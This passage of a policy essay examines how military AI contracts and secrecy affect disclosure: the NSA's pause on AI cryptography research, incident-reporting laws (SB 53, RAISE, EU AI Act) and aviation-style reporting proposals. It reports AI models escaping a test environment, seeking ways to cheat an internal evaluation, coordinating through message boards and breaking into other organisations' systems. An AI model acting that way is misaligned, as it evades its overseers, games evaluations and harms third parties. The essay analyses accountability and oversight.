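The Brennan Center writes that Congress, like the public, often cannot see whether military AI follows the laws of war. It adds that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor many of these systems properly because they are proprietary. Because both keep secrets, the military and the company can each lack some of the relevant information, and outsiders can lack most of it.

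### Research that stopped at the NSA's request

A developer can also come under pressure to keep its own research secret without any contract requiring it. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the developers had been discussing the weaknesses privately with the government since the summer. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

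The NSA asked AI companies to stop their cryptography research. Anthropic's has been on hold since October and Google halted its own in November, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said OpenAI had paused too, though VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. On 2 December, the NSA and American technology companies publicly warned that one or more important encryption methods were weaker than people had believed.

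Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They do not mention a pause, but they repeat the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which seems to be a polite objection to a pause.

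Whether to publish an attack and whether to keep looking for attacks are separate questions, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for publication. An attacker could use a published method at once, while organisations need time to move to post-quantum encryption, whose mathematics the weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. If they had published the method in December, even they might have been partly exposed for up to six months. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work from the developers.

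The warning gave defenders most of what they needed without revealing the method. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their moves to stronger encryption. But the warning also made the price of bitcoin fall sharply and let anyone hoping to break encryption know that a method is worth looking for.

The case for stopping the research is weaker. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign developers would do the work that American ones could not, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and apply to cryptography, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. A long pause would also keep the strongest American models from testing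 the new encryption as everyone hurries to adopt it, and people come to trust encryption when attempts to break it fail.

According to Geo News, the NSA is considering going further, with proposals that include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and giving the agency a first look at any significant finding. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results. Because the NSA also breaks codes, it might sometimes prefer to exploit a weakness for a while before anyone fixes it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was content to let the government decide "who sees what when", calling encryption a special case.

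Outsiders cannot check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Without the discovery dates, they also cannot tell how long the government knew about the weaknesses before it warned the public.

The episode is weak evidence about defence contracts. The NSA made its request because of what the models had found, and it approached Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded, as well as Google and OpenAI, which supply the Pentagon on terms it set. A developer that had never sold anything to the government would probably have received the same request. Anthropic is an imperfect comparison, though, because the NSA uses its Mythos model. The companies may also have agreed with the request, at least at first, since security researchers commonly keep a flaw quiet until others can fix it. The episode does show that an intelligence agency can halt a line of research, and keep the halt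 from the public for weeks, without a published order.

Encryption may not be the only subject treated this way. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that this is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the cooperation on encryption but cannot explain why officials keep the wider regime hidden. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), a June letter about the government's testing of AI, notes that under a presidential order the NSA's director decides when to share classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers. It argues that open findings help the whole research community. Under the order, a purely commercial model could do badly on a government test without its users hearing about it.

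### What share sales bring into the open

The need for capital also makes developers more open. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 to raise part of the huge sums it needed for compute, so it had to publish its accounts. Its prospectus revealed how much it spends on compute, what it owes suppliers and how much of its revenue comes from customers who break its rules. It also described the risks of its dispute with the Pentagon in more detail than a company would normally volunteer. A prospectus is usually more reliable than an announcement because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. A listed company must also keep publishing results every quarter.

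Securities law, however, exists to protect investors, who mostly need to know about money. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that threshold would be about $6.8 billion a year, 34 times the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement. Palantir is far above the threshold and reports its government share. A defence customer too small to be listed separately in a developer's accounts can still influence the developer's limits or research.

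Companies are not allowed to put classified information in their filings. What else they disclose depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a pause in one line of research may not qualify. The first press report of Anthropic's cryptography pause appears to have come on 3 December, two weeks after the company's shares began trading.

Outsiders also learn less from a stock market listing when the company has many other businesses. Alphabet publishes detailed accounts, but Google's AI sales to the military are far too small to stand out in them.

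### Letting outsiders see more

The easiest improvement would be for the Pentagon and the developers to publish the contract clauses that limit how the military may use a model. Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer who questioned OpenAI's wording, thought only publication could settle such doubts. An enemy would learn little from a ban on mass surveillance, which is a statement of policy, and the Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. The two sides could keep very specific exclusions secret, because an enemy might learn from them which military systems do not use AI.

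Published clauses would also let developers see what their rivals had accepted. That might help them hold to the same limits, as OpenAI said it wanted when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to everyone. But the Pentagon could also point to the contract with the weakest limits and ask other developers to match it. The public would learn only what the parties had promised, and someone with access would still have to check whether they kept their promises.

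Developers could also publish a system card for each government-only model. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through its usual safety tests, so most of the results should already exist. Developers could omit anything about classified tasks and still report how often the model refused harmful and permitted requests on unclassified tests. Publishing a model's weak spots might help attackers, but developers already take that risk with their commercial models. Anthropic has also published a company-wide risk report with one appendix redacted, so it already has a way to separate what it can release from what it can't.

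Evaluators can test a model on unclassified questions, but they need security clearances to see how it behaves with real intelligence files or how officials use it. The nuclear filter that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration is a useful precedent, although the company published only the filter's accuracy, not what the agency's experts had learned about Claude.

Security clearances take 243 days on average, about twice as long as GPT-5 stayed OpenAI's leading model. An evaluator who applied when a new model came out might not be cleared until after it had been replaced, so the government would need to keep a group of cleared evaluators ready. The evaluators would also need the right to access the developer's systems, because the Pentagon may not have the data.

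Keeping the evaluators independent is harder. The agency under examination could delay or withdraw an evaluator's clearance and would normally review the report for secrets before publication. An evaluator who expected to be hired again would have reason to be lenient. Congress could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluators itself and receiving their full reports through its intelligence and armed services committees, which already handle classified material. The public would then get a short verdict on whether the military had kept to the published limits. People would have to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence, but it would come from someone other than the developer or the military.

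## Does national security work make developers less willing to disclose incidents?

People usually learn about a harmful AI failure because someone close to it speaks up. When the failure happens on a military network, the developer may stay silent because it doesn't know about the failure, isn't allowed to disclose it, or would rather not. Only the last reason is unwillingness, but outsiders see no disclosure in any of the three cases.

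### Three reasons for silence

A developer that installs its model on a classified network may be unable to monitor it afterwards, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. Whether a developer has this problem depends on where the model runs and who keeps the logs. OpenAI serves the Pentagon from the cloud, so it would probably see at least some failures. A contract could also require the military to report failures to the developer, but it is not public whether any contract does.

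A developer that does know of an incident may be barred from disclosing it. Revealing classified information without permission can be a crime, and a contract can forbid discussing even unclassified work. The developer can still inform the customer, and its cleared staff can go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. If records released years later showed that a developer had reported a failure to any of them at the time, secrecy would explain why the public heard nothing.

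A developer may also choose not to disclose an incident, since an admission can reduce its sales and invite lawsuits. A defence contract could strengthen that motive, because the Pentagon can now replace a supplier that embarrasses it, and classification gives the developer an easy excuse for silence. The best evidence would come from incidents that developers are free to discuss, such as failures in their commercial products. If the Pentagon's suppliers disclosed these later or less fully than other developers did, defence work would be a plausible reason.

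### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law of its kind, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in the AGORA database (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its reporting duty does not apply to models trained with fewer operations, however capable they are.

The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, if anybody dies or is injured as a result. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This harm counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon such as a nuclear or biological one, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack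 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with nearly the same definitions as California's law. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes its shorter reporting deadline as a marked departure from the California law. Illinois has passed a similar act, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the New York and California laws. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

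| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline in the Act |
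| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Military and security work | "Catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity, and the law gives way to conflicting federal contracts | "Catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

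California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests, so the public does not see them. California's emergency office must write an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and New York's new office must do so from 2028. Both summaries must leave out anything that would compromise national security. California officials must "strongly consider" security risks before passing a report to another part of government. New York officials may weigh those risks at their discretion, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

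Both laws also let a developer redact parts of the safety documents it publishes if national security requires it. In California the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, so a reader would at least know that something was missing. It must also keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 has a much larger gap for defence work in its closing provisions. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The Pentagon and a developer could therefore agree a secrecy clause that exempts their joint work from the state's reporting duty. The word "strictly" may limit this exemption, since a clause that protected only operational details might still allow the developer to report the date and type of a failure. The developer does not have to tell the state that it is relying on the exemption.

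Suppose a model proposes a target, an officer approves it after a quick look, and the strike kills 60 civilians. California law would probably not require the developer to report this, because a human approved the strike and the government would call it lawful. If a military model escaped its operators' control and somebody died, the developer would have to report it, because the loss-of-control category has no exception for federal activity, though a secrecy clause could remove that duty.

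The exception for lawful federal activity was added late, and an analysis from the California Assembly lists it among amendments that narrowed the bill. Even without the exception, federal law would probably have limited the state's reach, because a state cannot authorise a company to hand over classified information.

The EU AI Act's national security exclusion is broad, but it applies only to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the French armed forces found a fault in a Mistral model that banks also used, Mistral would probably still have duties under the Act for the commercial version. A failure confined to a military system would most likely fall outside the Act.

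No federal law fills these gaps. In a July 2026 review, the law firm Paul Weiss found executive orders, a security memorandum and export directives but "no overarching set of federal regulations". President Trump nonetheless signed an order against state AI regulation days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to the National Law Review.

Officials in both states may let developers comply with a future federal reporting standard instead, if it is at least as strict, but only New York would require copies of the reports. If California accepted such a standard, developers based there could send incident reports to the federal government without the state receiving them. Writing the standard would be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal proposal, points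 out that four years after Congress passed a cyber-incident reporting law, there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

### What developers admitted about commercial models

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, announced that an intruder had made more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to KQED. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had escaped a secure test environment and were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Fortune counted two models, while Bloomberg counted three.

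OpenAI staff gave more details in August, when they told a security conference that the models had coordinated through message boards. About 1,200 agents found one board and 700 joined the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic said its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. Meta then became the third large developer to disclose such an incident (Nolan, 2026).

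No law required them to do so. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a state hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The hack had not killed or injured anybody, and nobody suggested that it had caused $1 billion in damage.

All three companies disclosed incidents, although their relations with the Pentagon were very different. OpenAI supplied the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic had been excluded, and Meta gave its model away. A defence contract evidently did not stop OpenAI from admitting a serious and embarrassing failure. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit, so silence would have been dangerous for OpenAI. Once OpenAI had disclosed, the others could admit similar incidents with less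 damage to their reputations.

There are also signs that OpenAI is reluctant to disclose safety information for reasons unrelated to military work. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its latest commercial models, including one on loss of control, and might have broken Californian law (reported in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Three months before OpenAI signed its classified agreement, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had found no public information about how the company would report serious incidents. If OpenAI were slow to report a failure on a military network, these precedents would be reason enough to doubt that the military had caused the delay.

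The Hugging Face case suggests how defence work could keep an incident hidden even if the company behaves exactly as it does elsewhere. Hugging Face was an independent victim, free to publish what had happened. If a military model broke into the wrong computer, the victim might be a contractor bound by secrecy, or a foreign government whose complaint few Americans would believe. The victim might also never find out, because military hacking tools are built to avoid detection.

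Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, now wants it to cover models still in training or testing. Reportable incidents would include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it would also cover every authorised military hacking operation, since these are meant to get past security controls. A rule that worked for both would have to depend on whether the model had attacked a target its operators had not assigned.

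California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory standards in November. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of SB 53, argues that the state still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Stricter state rules will have little effect on military work if they keep the exception for federal contracts.

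### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Press reports in early 2026 linked Claude to US military operations in Venezuela and Iran. Anthropic would not discuss particular operations, and Amodei said he did not know whether its tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school.

Refusing to discuss an operation is consistent with all three reasons for silence. Amodei's answer is more informative, because we would expect it from a company that could not see into the network. Anthropic was also in open conflict with the Pentagon by then and had little reason to protect it from embarrassment. This suggests that the company stayed quiet more because of ignorance or secrecy than to please the customer. But Anthropic also had its own reason for silence, since no company wants customers to associate its product with the deaths of children.

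No public evidence shows that a model caused the mistake at the school. If one did, the mistake would be among the deadliest AI failures on record, and SB 53 probably would not have required anyone to report it.

It's also unclear how much of this counts as incident disclosure. A model that helps choose a lawful target has done what the customer wanted, and a company that doesn't disclose it is protecting a customer's confidence, as a bank or law firm would. Disclosure becomes a safety matter when the model makes a mistake, which the developer may be the last to learn about.

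### Safety measures behind closed doors

The federal government's response to the summer's incidents was mostly private. In June, Trump had ordered agencies to design a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days in advance, and classified benchmarks would determine which models qualified, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (Coleman, 2026).

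On 4 August, about two weeks after OpenAI's admission, officials met Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and smaller companies to review a draft framework for evaluating AI models. The White House did not plan to publish it, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) described the cooperation in Defense One. It also covered lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy and technology companies' ideas for continuing to receive federal contracts. The public does not know what the measures are or whether they require developers to report incidents.

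Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Semafor published a more relaxed view, that the government had not yet built much worth hiding. Both may be right, because even if there is only an unfinished draft now, that is a poor reason to keep the final version secret.

Companies and officials discussed both safety and federal business the week of the meeting, which gives some support to the idea that developers consider their contracts when deciding what to say. But Anthropic attended while the Pentagon was excluding it, and Meta attended even though it wasn't selling its model. Officials wanted to talk to them because of what their models could do. The incidents were already public, so the secrecy was about the remedy.

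The public agreement that followed was voluntary. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

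### How the Air Force investigates a crash

Military aviation has long had to combine secrecy with learning from accidents. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two inquiries, one of them by a safety board that tries to find the cause quickly to prevent another crash. The board can promise witnesses that their statements will be used only to prevent accidents, not for punishment or lawsuits. The Air Force can make the same promise to the companies that built or maintained the aircraft. These statements and the board's conclusions stay confidential.

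An accident board then examines the crash separately and writes a report for families and the public. The safety board gives it the factual evidence, such as flight data, but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview witnesses again.

This arrangement disadvantages people who are hurt. In 1973 an Air Force captain, Richard Hoover, was badly injured when he ejected from his aircraft. He sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment, which then asked for the statements witnesses had given to safety investigators. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them. People suing over a crash therefore cannot get the most candid evidence about it. The Air Force accepts this because it thinks witnesses would otherwise say less.

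A similar system for AI could address each reason for silence. Investigators with clearances would collect logs from the military, so the developer's lack of access would matter less. They would keep the full file classified. They could also promise that the Pentagon would not use a developer's admissions to end its contract, which would make it safer to be candid. A second team would publish a short account giving the date, the kind of failure, any harm done and whether the fault was fixed. This account would be close to the report SB 53 already requires developers to send to the state, which needs only the date, a short plain statement, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

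The channel would also help civilians if it let the developer repair its public models, because a fault that appears on a classified network may also exist in the version that millions of people use. The developer would need permission to fix the fault everywhere without saying where it learned of it.

The comparison with aviation has a serious weakness, because a crash is hard to overlook, whereas a model's mistake may look like an analyst's and so never prompt an inquiry. The rules would need to trigger an inquiry even when nobody blames the model. One possibility is to examine the model's logs whenever the military investigates civilian deaths from a strike whose target the model helped choose. That would depend on the military carrying out such investigations, and the Pentagon has cut its work on risks to civilians.

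The promise about contracts would also be hard to keep. An air force usually repairs a flaw in aircraft it already owns, because replacing the fleet would take years. The Pentagon can switch to another developer's model far more quickly, and a commander who has lost confidence in the current model would want to do so. A more realistic promise might be to give developers time to fix failures they report promptly.

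### Who would receive the reports

Civil aviation is a useful model for who should run an incident-reporting system. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which shares the lessons without the names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the scheme, but NASA runs it and cannot punish anybody. An AI equivalent would need staff with security clearances at a body that neither buys nor uses the models, which rules out the Pentagon and the NSA.

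The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would be the obvious place to send incident reports, but a developer that had fallen out with the administration would hesitate to disclose its failures there. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. An office that answered to Congress would be a safer choice, although members of Congress also leak information.

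Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice. In any case, the agreement would not help much with classified incidents, because one company's clearance does not entitle it to another company's classified information.

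*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, proposed relying on companies' expertise while checking their claims. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report suggested a public registry of AI incidents like those for aircraft and medicines. Such a registry could list the short public accounts of military incidents beside the commercial ones, making it easier to see whether military reports arrived later or contained less detail.

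Employees can report an incident when their company doesn't, but their legal protection is limited. SB 53 protects those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer whom OpenAI sends to a military headquarters to keep its system running could easily fall outside it, although California's general whistleblower law might still apply. That engineer could be the only employee who saw the failure. If the information were classified, the engineer could report it only to someone cleared to receive it, so the law would have to specify who that was.

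### Why the missing reports cannot be counted

Nobody outside government can say how many incidents on classified networks have gone unreported. The absence of public reports is weak evidence about disclosure, because there might be none even if every developer were completely open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed five intrusions between them last summer. Suppose that military work makes up 2% of developers' activity, roughly Dubach's estimate of governments' share of Anthropic's revenue, and that incidents happen in proportion. We would then expect about 0.1 military incidents for every five commercial ones, and the chance of none would be about 90%. If military work were ten times as risky, the chance of none would still be about 37%. This is only a rough guide, because all five intrusions arose in testing.

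California's emergency office must give the legislature the first official summary of critical incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The threshold for a critical incident is so high that the summary may list very few. It would be more informative about defence work if developers had to notify the state each time they relied on the exception for federal contracts, even without saying what had happened. A rising number of these notices would show that developers were keeping real incidents secret.

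The dates of commercial incidents would help show whether national security work makes developers less willing to disclose them. If every developer published when it discovered each incident and when it told the public, researchers could compare the delays at Pentagon suppliers with those at other developers, and each supplier's delays before and after it signed. Google would be a useful case because it accepted the classified terms in April 2026 and has a long record of commercial products.

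The Pentagon would have to supply any incident numbers for classified networks. The armed services already publish their rate of serious aircraft accidents per 100,000 flight hours. An equivalent for AI would need a count of failures above some level of harm and a measure of use, such as the number of requests. The Pentagon could publish both without naming missions.
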